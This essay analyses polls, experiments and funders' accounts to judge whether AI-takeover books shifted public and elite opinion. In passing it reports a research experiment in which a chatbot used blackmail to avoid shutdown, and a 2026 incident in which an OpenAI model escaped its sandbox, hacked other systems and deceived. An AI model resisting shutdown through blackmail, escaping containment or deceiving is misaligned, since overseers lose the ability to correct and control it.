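The largest change in any of these American poll series came when no major book on AI takeover had recently come out. Pew has regularly asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
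| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Pew's samples run from about 5,000 to more than 11,000 people, so a rise of 14 points in eight months is far too large to be explained by sampling error. ChatGPT had been out for two weeks at the time of the December 2022 survey, and by the following summer many people had tried it or read about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* came out in September, after the rise.

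Concern then stayed almost level for two years, while AI improved greatly and more books came out. The jump therefore looks like a reaction to a product's release and the news about it. People who wrote takeover books may still have contributed. Tegmark's institute organised the March letter, and Russell signed both. But they were acting as campaigners, and might have done the same without having written books.

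Monmouth's question about the human race roughly tracks the more specific fear. In late January 2023, 55 percent of the 805 adults Monmouth polled were worried, up from 44 percent in 2015. Chance alone would rarely produce an 11-point gap between samples of that size. Both open letters came out after the interviews, so they can't explain the rise. ChatGPT, which had been out for two months, might explain it, as might eight years of films and news stories, or *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, which all appeared between the two polls. With only two polls, nobody can tell whether worry rose steadily or all at once.

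Monmouth also asked whether AI would do more good than harm to society. In 2023, 9 percent said it would do more good, compared with 20 percent in a 1987 national poll. Optimism fell, but over a period that includes nearly the whole history of the personal computer and the internet.

In YouGov polls, concern that AI could end the human race did not rise steadily after 2023. It stood at 46 percent in April 2023, fell below 40 percent in early 2025 and was 43 percent that summer, shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published. Shifts of several points in either direction were therefore normal without such a book.

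### Before and after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book came out in September 2025. Quinnipiac University polled Americans that April and again in March 2026, when it surveyed 1,397 people with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Between the two polls, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. The rise is larger than chance would explain, and its timing is consistent with the book having had an effect.

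The details make the book a less likely cause. The share who expected more good fell by four points, from 38 to 34 percent, while the share with no opinion fell by seven. Most of the net rise therefore matches a fall in the number of undecided people, as would happen if people were simply paying more attention to AI. The share who expected fewer jobs rose more, from 56 to 70 percent, and concern about one's own job rose from 21 to 30 percent of workers. Yudkowsky and Soares say little about jobs. Heavy news coverage of layoffs is a simpler explanation for the 14-point rise in pessimism about work, although a book about extinction could make people gloomier about everything to do with AI.

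| | *Superintelligence* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2014 | September 2025 |
| Question | General view of robots (European Union) | AI's effect on daily life (United States) |
| Last reading before | Early 2012: 70% positive | April 2025: 44% more harm than good |
| Next reading after | Late 2014: 64% positive | March 2026: 55% more harm than good |
| Margin of error on the change | About 1 point | About 5 points |
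| Confounders | Warnings by Hawking and Musk; a decline that may have begun before the book | "AI 2027"; GPT-5; the October 2025 open letter; news about jobs; paid online campaigns |

Both rows of readings use general questions because the pollsters repeated those. If YouGov's figure for concern about the end of the human race had risen from 43 to 50 percent by the end of 2025, that would have been better evidence of the book's influence than Quinnipiac's 11-point change. However, "AI 2027" and the October letter would have explained the rise equally well.

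Polls also allow a crude version of the exposure test, comparing people who know a lot about AI with people who do not. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, against 31 percent of those who knew hardly anything. That knowledge could come from reading Yudkowsky, but it could equally come from writing software for a living. Annenberg separated hearing about AI from using it. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. Once the researchers controlled for use, how much people had heard about AI no longer predicted how negative their views were. If takeover stories were a large part of what people heard, and frightened them, one would expect those who had heard the most to be gloomier than others who used AI equally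 often. But Annenberg did not ask what they had heard.

### The campaigns of 2026

By 2026 the book was a small part of a broader effort to alarm the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that donors to AI safety groups had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, and that the groups then began paying for popular videos. The Future of Life Institute funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported established video makers on condition that 60 percent of their posts during the program were about AI's effects on society.

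ControlAI, a British non-profit, received about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further into the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. These view counts are hundreds of times larger than the book's early sales, although one person can account for several views.

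The trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views on YouTube. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI.

Annenberg's two surveys allow a partial check on that charge. The first ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and the second from 16 June to 19 July, and the film opened in cinemas between them. The share of adults who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42 percent in the first survey and 39 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also hardly changed, from 65 to 68 percent. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and a campaign could have raised fear of it without affecting these answers. But it evidently did not make the public more negative about AI in general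 during those months, and much of the rise in negative views that Quinnipiac recorded had happened by March.

Opposition to new data centres in people's own area did rise quickly between Annenberg's surveys, from 49 to 61 percent. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons in March, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Fear of what AI might do was not on the list, so the poll can't show how many people would have chosen it. But frequent users of AI were about as opposed as people who never used it, which suggests that most opponents were thinking about their neighbourhood.

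Polls from late 2026 will be even harder to interpret, since they also come after the September warnings by researchers at Anthropic. Analysts can't treat the campaigns purely as confounders and subtract their effect. Hank Green, the presenter whose programme ControlAI sponsored, interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his own channel without being paid to. If that interview frightened a viewer, the fear would come partly from the book, but the viewer would probably tell a pollster that it came from YouTube.

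## What experiments show when people meet these arguments

An experiment that randomly assigns what people read can separate a book's effect on opinion from the effects of other events at the time, which polls can't do. Few researchers have run such experiments on takeover arguments, and those who have mostly used headlines, short articles or essays.

### Why chance has to choose the readers

Suppose researchers ask 100 people how likely AI is to cause human extinction, give them a chapter on the subject to read, and then ask again. The average answer rises from 20 to 27 percent. The chapter may not have caused the whole increase. Some people will have raised their answers because they had spent an hour thinking about AI or guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

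Now suppose that another 100 people, randomly chosen from the same pool, answer the same questions before and after reading a chapter about volcanoes, and their average rises from 20 to 23 percent. The best estimate of the AI chapter's effect is then four points, rather than the seven we would get from surveying only the first group.

The lot makes the two groups alike on average from the start, and the week's news reaches both equally.

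### An evening at Harvard

A before-and-after survey with no comparison group is the closest anyone has come to measuring how a takeover book affects an audience. It surveyed people at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares made the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

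People answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after. The main one was ESPAI's question about extinction or severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report on a survey of people at an event that about 180 attended. Of these, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89. The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

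The median rose much more, from 50 to 70 percent, but people answered in ranges, so it could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Someone who went from 59 to 61 percent would count as having moved 20 points.

People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
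| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The overall change can be rebuilt from these groups by multiplying each mean change by the number of people:

(15 × 12) + (31 × 10) + (32 × 3) − (10 × 4) = 546

546 ÷ 88 = 6.2 points

The two overall means differ by 6.4 points. The small discrepancy arises from rounding and because the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

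People who had heard a moderate amount contributed 310 of the 546, more than half, so the result depends heavily on who came. If each group had reacted as it did at Harvard, an audience with two newcomers for every person who had heard a great deal would have moved by an average of (2 × 12 + 3) ÷ 3 = 9 points.

None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the objections, such as that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. That may be so, but two people are very weak evidence. Participants also reported their prior knowledge only at the end, when those who had just learned a lot might have been more inclined to answer "a little".

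The evening also raised the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate from 17 to 28 percent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

Without a control group, nobody knows how much of this change the argument caused. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may not want to contradict him, even anonymously. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and their median estimate on arrival was already ten times that of the AI researchers in ESPAI. Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the mean change among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4 points instead of 6.

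The study's two authors were both on stage, and one had written the book. They acknowledge most of these problems, and they published the unflattering result for experts. But they did not survey the audience again, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

One audience barely changed its views after hearing both sides at equal length. In a public debate in June 2023, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports an opening vote of 67 percent for the motion and 33 percent against. According to the organiser, Munk Debates (2023), only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions by the end, and the headline it reprinted suggests that the shift was towards the sceptics.

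The contrast with Harvard is smaller than it looks, because a yes-or-no vote misses most changes of mind. Someone whose estimate falls from 80 to 60 percent would probably vote the same way both times. Most people reading a takeover book hear only the author's side, so the Harvard evening is probably the better guide to their first reaction, though the debate may better reflect their views after they have also read the reviews.

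### Articles, videos and fear

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested seven news items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Participants' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI rose most, by 11 points, after a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down advanced AI development, as his book did two years later. A CNN video in which Stuart Russell explained why AI experiments should pause raised estimates by 9 points. An article co-written by the Observatory's director was among the least effective, raising them by about 4 points.

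An earlier round in December 2022 included a CNN video that did unusually well. Most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, author of *Our Final Invention*.

These tests also had no control group, and one of their measures was almost certain to show an increase in awareness. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction, watched or read something about AI causing human extinction, and then listed three events again. Anyone who added AI to the list counted as more aware. Material about another extinction risk, such as volcanoes, would probably have led more participants to list that risk.

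Outside events can quickly change the answers people give before seeing any material. In December 2022, 6.9 percent of participants put AI on their first list. Four months later, 12.3 percent of a new group did. ChatGPT had become famous in between, and at least 80 percent of the April participants had heard of it.

Better evidence comes from an Oxford master's dissertation, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* The experiment randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read a fearful article about catastrophic risks from AI, which dwelt on the dangers. A second read a hopeful article, which described promising work to prevent them, and a third read a mixture of the two. The control group read none of these articles.

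The fearful article raised people's perception of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9 percent chose the highest of seven levels for existential risk from AI, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who chose the lowest level was a third of the control group's. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, this is good evidence that even one short article can alarm people, at least for a few minutes.

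All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development more than the other two did.

If books work in the same way, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should produce more alarm than Russell's *Human Compatible*, but not necessarily more support for ordinary regulation. The dissertation can't establish that, because it used only one article for each tone and something else about the articles may have made the difference. The author also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

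Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think that a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is likely to backfire. They argue that people reminded of death protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs, so the title may catch their attention but lead them to dismiss the message. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise people in every demographic group, and the themes of jobs and children did best.

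The psychological theory is the weaker part of this argument. A large replication project failed to reproduce a classic experiment on reminders of death, and people who read the fearful article in the Oxford dissertation became more worried, although the theory predicts that they would dismiss it. The message test is harder to discount because it concerns what might make people act. Someone can find extinction more likely after reading about it and still do nothing. Most of the voters who told The Argument's pollsters that AI could end humanity apparently planned to do nothing about it.

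Hardly anyone has compared the framings used in the books. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, randomly gave 100 people one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. Answers ran from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned):

| Text | Mean change in concern |
|---|---|
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 1.88 |
| Experts' warnings | 1.52 |
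| An analogy for superintelligence, with an eight-year-old in charge | 1.36 |
| AI takes its goals literally and seeks power to reach them | 1.24 |

The story about gradual loss of control, which is close to the dependence framing, ranked as the most persuasive of the four texts. The argument about literal goals ranked last, although Wilson had found it effective in conversations with friends. But if all four texts were equally persuasive, differences this large would still appear in about 18 percent of such experiments. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and there was no control group that read a text on another subject. The questions also asked people to judge whether they had changed their own minds, which encourages them to say yes.

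### Experts read Russell

AI researchers may be harder to persuade, either because they know more or because they have already made up their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this in the same survey that found few experts had heard of instrumental convergence. Most of the 111 participants were academic researchers, and 87 continued past the reading.

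Software randomly gave each of them one of four passages:

- "Myths and Moonshine" by Russell, which sets out the literal-instruction argument that ESPAI also uses.
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose famous warning is mostly about other technologies.
- "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which describes a vivid scenario in the near future.
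- A *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the control.

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, including that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated and that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. On average, they became slightly more concerned, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing.

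Field thinks the result may reflect settled worldviews that a short text can't dislodge. The experiment was too small to show this. With 87 people and four passages, each group had about 22 members. Their answers typically varied by about 1.2 points, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups' final ratings is

1.96 × 1.2 × √(1/22 + 1/22) = 0.7 points.

Comparing each person's two answers would reduce the margin of error somewhat, but probably not below 0.4. In much larger experiments on the public, short texts about existential risk moved answers by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. An effect of that size on experts would most likely have gone undetected.

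One expert dismissed a new argument partly because it resembled earlier popular books. In a written comment, the expert complained that the passage extrapolated trends the way Ray Kurzweil does in his books, and called it "bullshit thinking".

### A real incident

Most takeover books had to rely on thought experiments because nothing like a takeover had happened. A real example occurred in the summer of 2026, while the research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk on American focus groups. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds of testing in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened.

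In the July round, Engagious's script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, the full story emerged of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident, which is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer regarded the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

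The explanation is believable, because listeners have reason to suspect an executive who warns about a product while selling it, and an event is harder to dismiss than an opinion. But Engagious did not run a randomised experiment. The second round took place two to three weeks after the first, and the script had changed in other ways. For example, it now included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a claim that AI was dehumanising had replaced the claim that it made people dumber. Engagious gives no participant numbers or scores.

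The incident reminded people of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. All the examples Engagious lists are films or television programmes, which suggests that many Americans think of screen stories when they try to picture a machine out of control. The new script may have encouraged this by mentioning Hollywood.

In the July round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Readers who finish a book unconvinced about takeover may therefore still support regulation.

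### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

If the distraction charge is right, people who start to worry about extinction should worry less about biased software or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a prediction after seeing the results.

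Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

The existential headlines had these effects, compared with reading nothing:

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
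|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction claim were right, the six figures in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is negative, and it comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact. This result supports the critics, but it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

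Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. If all 69 were false, three or four would still look true by chance at the usual threshold, so Hoes and Gilardi applied a stricter test that allows for this. In the table, only the two effects on existential catastrophe and the 0.18 rise for immediate harms pass that test. The negative figure narrowly fails.

If anything, existential headlines made people slightly more worried about everything AI might do. Participants in all groups still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Five headlines are much less than a book, and reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book might make someone less interested in biased software. But there is no experimental evidence that this happens, and critics who claim it does should now provide some.

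The experiments are less informative about institutions than about individuals. A survey respondent can give every danger the maximum score, but a parliamentary committee that spends two of its ten yearly hearings on extinction has eight left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from other dangers, but points out that the results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

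*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks one version of the institutional charge into two steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment in AI, which would then have to draw effort away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the hype, that ChatGPT attracted investment and the resulting rush made people worry about extinction. This fits the polls, in which concern jumped after ChatGPT and not after a book. Whatever caused the investment boom, an official might still neglect biased software because of a story about superintelligence.

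### Whether the effect lasts

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read one of the takeover books, or even a chapter of one. The best substitute is a 2016 experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, who asked more than 3,000 of his readers to read an essay and then questioned them again a month later (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Slate Star Codex).

The last digit of each participant's date of birth determined which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI was dangerous, including Lyle Cantor's "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI". The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether the universe is a simulation and served as a placebo. This method is nearly as good as random assignment, because the day of the month on which people are born is unrelated to how much they fear AI.

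Average concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and the four AI essays raised it significantly more than the placebo did. Readers became more inclined to think that a superintelligent machine would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8). Their average answer on whether human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years stayed at 7.3, apparently because most already accepted that it would.

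After a month, about two-thirds of the rise remained. It faded most among readers of the essay on Russell and Bostrom, which Alexander attributed to chance. That essay was also by far the shortest, and several readers found it dull.

Alexander's readers were unusual. Sixty percent already knew the debate fairly well, and many admired him, so they may have been polite about the essays he chose. One commenter noted that participants could easily tell what the AI essays were for. About a third of participants did not return for the second survey. If those who had lost interest in AI were the most likely to drop out, the essays' effect faded faster than the surveys showed.

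Research on other subjects suggests that the effect might last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of a chatbot's immediate effect on people's political views remained after a month. The study also found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI model, which may be one reason an evening of questions and answers changed people's views at Harvard.

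If the Harvard audience's 6.4-point change faded at rates between these two, 2 to 4 points would have remained by mid-April. A book might have more effect because it takes hours to read and repeats its argument many times, or less because readers can put it down.

### An experiment with real books

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to receive the whole of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or an equally gripping book about another danger, such as pandemics. Some people could get *Human Compatible* instead, to compare the effect of describing an AI that seizes power with that of describing one that follows instructions literally. Researchers with no stake in the result would ask the same questions beforehand, a month later and a year later.

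Experiments should also ask people to give something up. For example, participants could divide $20 between a charity working to prevent human extinction, one working to reduce bias in software, and themselves. This would be a much better test than rating scales of whether concern about extinction distracts people from bias, because a dollar given to one charity can't go to another.

An experiment to test whether reading a book changes opinion would need many participants. If reading it raised the share who worry about takeover from 50 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. But many people never open a free book. If only half of them read it, the difference between the groups would shrink to 5 points, and each group would need about 1,560 people. If a third of the participants then failed to answer the final survey,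 each group would have to start with about 2,340. An experiment on two books would therefore be roughly the size of Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, with the added cost of mailing the books.

MIRI could have run a cheaper experiment in 2026, when it gave away 1,000 e-book copies. If it had invited more applications than it had copies, chosen the recipients by lottery and later questioned both winners and losers, it would have had a small randomised experiment on people who want to read the book. A lottery would not work for the readers who might matter most, such as heads of government and billionaires, because there are too few of them to divide into groups.

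## What readers with money or influence said the books did to them

The best evidence of a book's influence on billionaires and company founders is what they have said about reading it, along with records of what they thought before and did afterward.

A reader's statement that a book changed their mind is strong evidence if they name the book as a reason, had a different view on record beforehand, and soon acted in line with the new one. Few statements meet all three conditions.

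| Reader | Book | What the reader did | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Wrote a famous warning in 2000 | Strong: he described his reading in the warning itself |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Went into research on general AI | Moderate: he credited the book, but two decades later |
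| Holden Karnofsky, head of Open Philanthropy | *Superintelligence* | Led a large funder into AI risk | Strong for the book's reception, weak for its argument |
| Ben Mann, co-founder of Anthropic | *Superintelligence* | Went to work on AI safety | Moderate: he credited the book, but nine years later |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | *Superintelligence* | Recommended it several times | Moderate for his opinions, but no known gift followed |
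| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | *Superintelligence* | Gave $10 million for safety research and about $38 million to OpenAI | Weak: he was already alarmed and gave other reasons |
| Sam Altman, co-founder of OpenAI | *Superintelligence* | Helped to start OpenAI | Weak: he praised the book but did not call it a reason |
| Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Endorsed it | None: he did not say it changed his mind |

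### What Musk read and what he funded

Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes a second tweet from that day, in which Musk hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence but thought this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) reported that Musk had just read *Superintelligence*. By October he had also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

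The word "increasingly" suggests that Bostrom made Musk more pessimistic, but Musk had already been worried for two years. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that in 2012 Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, told Musk that superintelligent machines might decide to dispose of humanity. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, and at the end of 2013 he tried to stop Google from buying the company.

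In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He was already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which noted that he made the gift after attending a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute (CSER, 2015). Many leading AI researchers had signed an open letter from the institute calling for such research. Kumar (2015) wrote in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that their agreement moved Musk to give, and Musk said much the same at the time. Bostrom's book may have helped persuade some of the signatories, but Musk did not mention it when he explained the gift.

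Nearly 300 teams applied for the money, and 37 shared about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the Cambridge centre and the institute led by the book's author, Bostrom, would share a £1 million grant from Musk's money.

Musk then put about $38 million into OpenAI between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). In April 2026, he testified about OpenAI's origin in his lawsuit against the company. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk told the jury that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *Terminator*.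 Roytburg's report of the testimony does not mention Bostrom.

There are reasons to be careful with the story of the insult. Musk told the court that his fears crystallised at a meeting with Page in 2015, whereas Isaacson places the insult at Musk's birthday party in 2013. The two men may have argued about it more than once, or Musk may have misremembered. He also had a motive to present himself as a guardian of safety, since he was suing OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. Isaacson gives the same account of that meeting, but Musk is the only participant he quotes.

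If the story is right, the idea that machines will succeed people had more to do with the founding of OpenAI than *Superintelligence* did. Page had argued that machines surpassing people would be the next stage of evolution, which is close to what Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil wrote. Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012, so Page could have heard the idea from him without reading a book. Musk also read fiction. When he told Isaacson that his company xAI would build a machine that seeks the truth about the universe, Isaacson recognised the plot of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a childhood favourite of Musk's.

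### Gates the recommender

Gates was worried about AI before his first known recommendation of *Superintelligence*. Emerj, a trade site that lists his remarks on AI, reports that he voiced concern in an online question session on 28 January 2015 and brought up the book on 29 March, at a forum in China where he appeared with Musk. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* reports that he recommended it again in June 2016, together with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, an enthusiastic introduction to machine learning. On the same occasion he called AI "the holy grail" of computer science.

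Bill Gates described the books' influence on him most clearly in a March 2023 blog post. He listed *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* among three books that had shaped his thinking about AI, though he said he did not agree with everything in them. This is better evidence of influence than a recommendation, which may mean only that a book is interesting. But the post was mostly about how AI could improve health and education, and Gates is not known to have followed it with a large gift for research on takeover.

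### The funder that changed its mind

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In its case study, the University of Oxford says the funder committed $114,813,767 to projects on risks from advanced AI between 2015 and 2020. The funder's largest grants in that period included $30 million for OpenAI and $55 million to start a research centre on technology and national security at Georgetown University. Much of the money therefore went to work that has little to do with Bostrom's argument.

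In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, the funder's head, says one reason he was convinced was that he "saw how *Superintelligence* was received". The case study is nearly right in saying that he named the book itself. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains the difference and shows what he had read and whom he had met before the book came out.

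| When | What he read or whom he met | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| From 2007 | Michael Vassar, Carl Shulman and others, who told him about Eliezer Yudkowsky's views and Bostrom's earlier paper on existential risk | Fascinating, but experts probably had good reasons to ignore it |
| By 2010 | The blogs *Less Wrong* and *Overcoming Bias*, and more talks with Vassar, by then president of Yudkowsky's institute | AI carried enormous risks, but the institute was not a good use of money |
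| 2011–12 | The institute's supporters, and friends in technical jobs | The institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI |
| 2013 | People who worked in AI, after he moved to San Francisco | They were not interested in the risk, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons |
| January–June 2014 | A few AI researchers, for a formal inquiry | Acting now would probably help |
| Before July 2014 | *Superintelligence*, which he skimmed | Much like the institute's arguments, only clearer |

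Karnofsky's earlier writing records part of this. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, he wrote that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of AI's dangers. He set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). His main technical objection was that engineers could build AI as a tool, which suggests a plan and leaves people to carry it out, instead of as an agent that acts on its own. He suspected that computer scientists ignored Yudkowsky because they knew of some objection like this.

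Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's book, but it attracted a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The published criticisms did not impress Karnofsky, and none that he saw from AI researchers used his own argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. He concluded that the experts had no unpublished rebuttal and had mostly not thought about the problem. He calls this the most dramatic change in his thinking on the question.

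Bostrom therefore gave Karnofsky hardly any new arguments. He restated the old ones in a form that well-known people were willing to discuss in public, which was easier for an Oxford professor published by a university press than for Yudkowsky's institute.

Karnofsky would probably have changed his mind without the book, though later. His inquiry began six months before it appeared, and by June 2014 he was already leaning towards making AI risk a priority. He also credits the January 2015 conference, advances in machine learning that made his tools seem harder to build, and improvements at Yudkowsky's institute. Reports from the conference might have been enough to convince him, although some of the researchers may have attended because of the book.

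How much credit the book deserves depends on how much later Open Philanthropy would have started without it. Suppose it had started a year later and then made the same grants in the same order. If it spent evenly, at about $20 million a year, its total by 2020 would have been about $95 million instead of $115 million, and the book would deserve credit for the $20 million difference. If Karnofsky would never have changed his mind without the book, it would deserve credit for nearly all of the $115 million. His own timeline makes the smaller figure more plausible.

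Oxford also cites an email in which a programme officer at the funder called Bostrom's institute an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". The compliment is probably sincere, but the two organisations were close. The funder had given the institute money, and Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had moved from the institute to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thinks his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor, but most people would play down their friends' influence, and his claim is hard to check.

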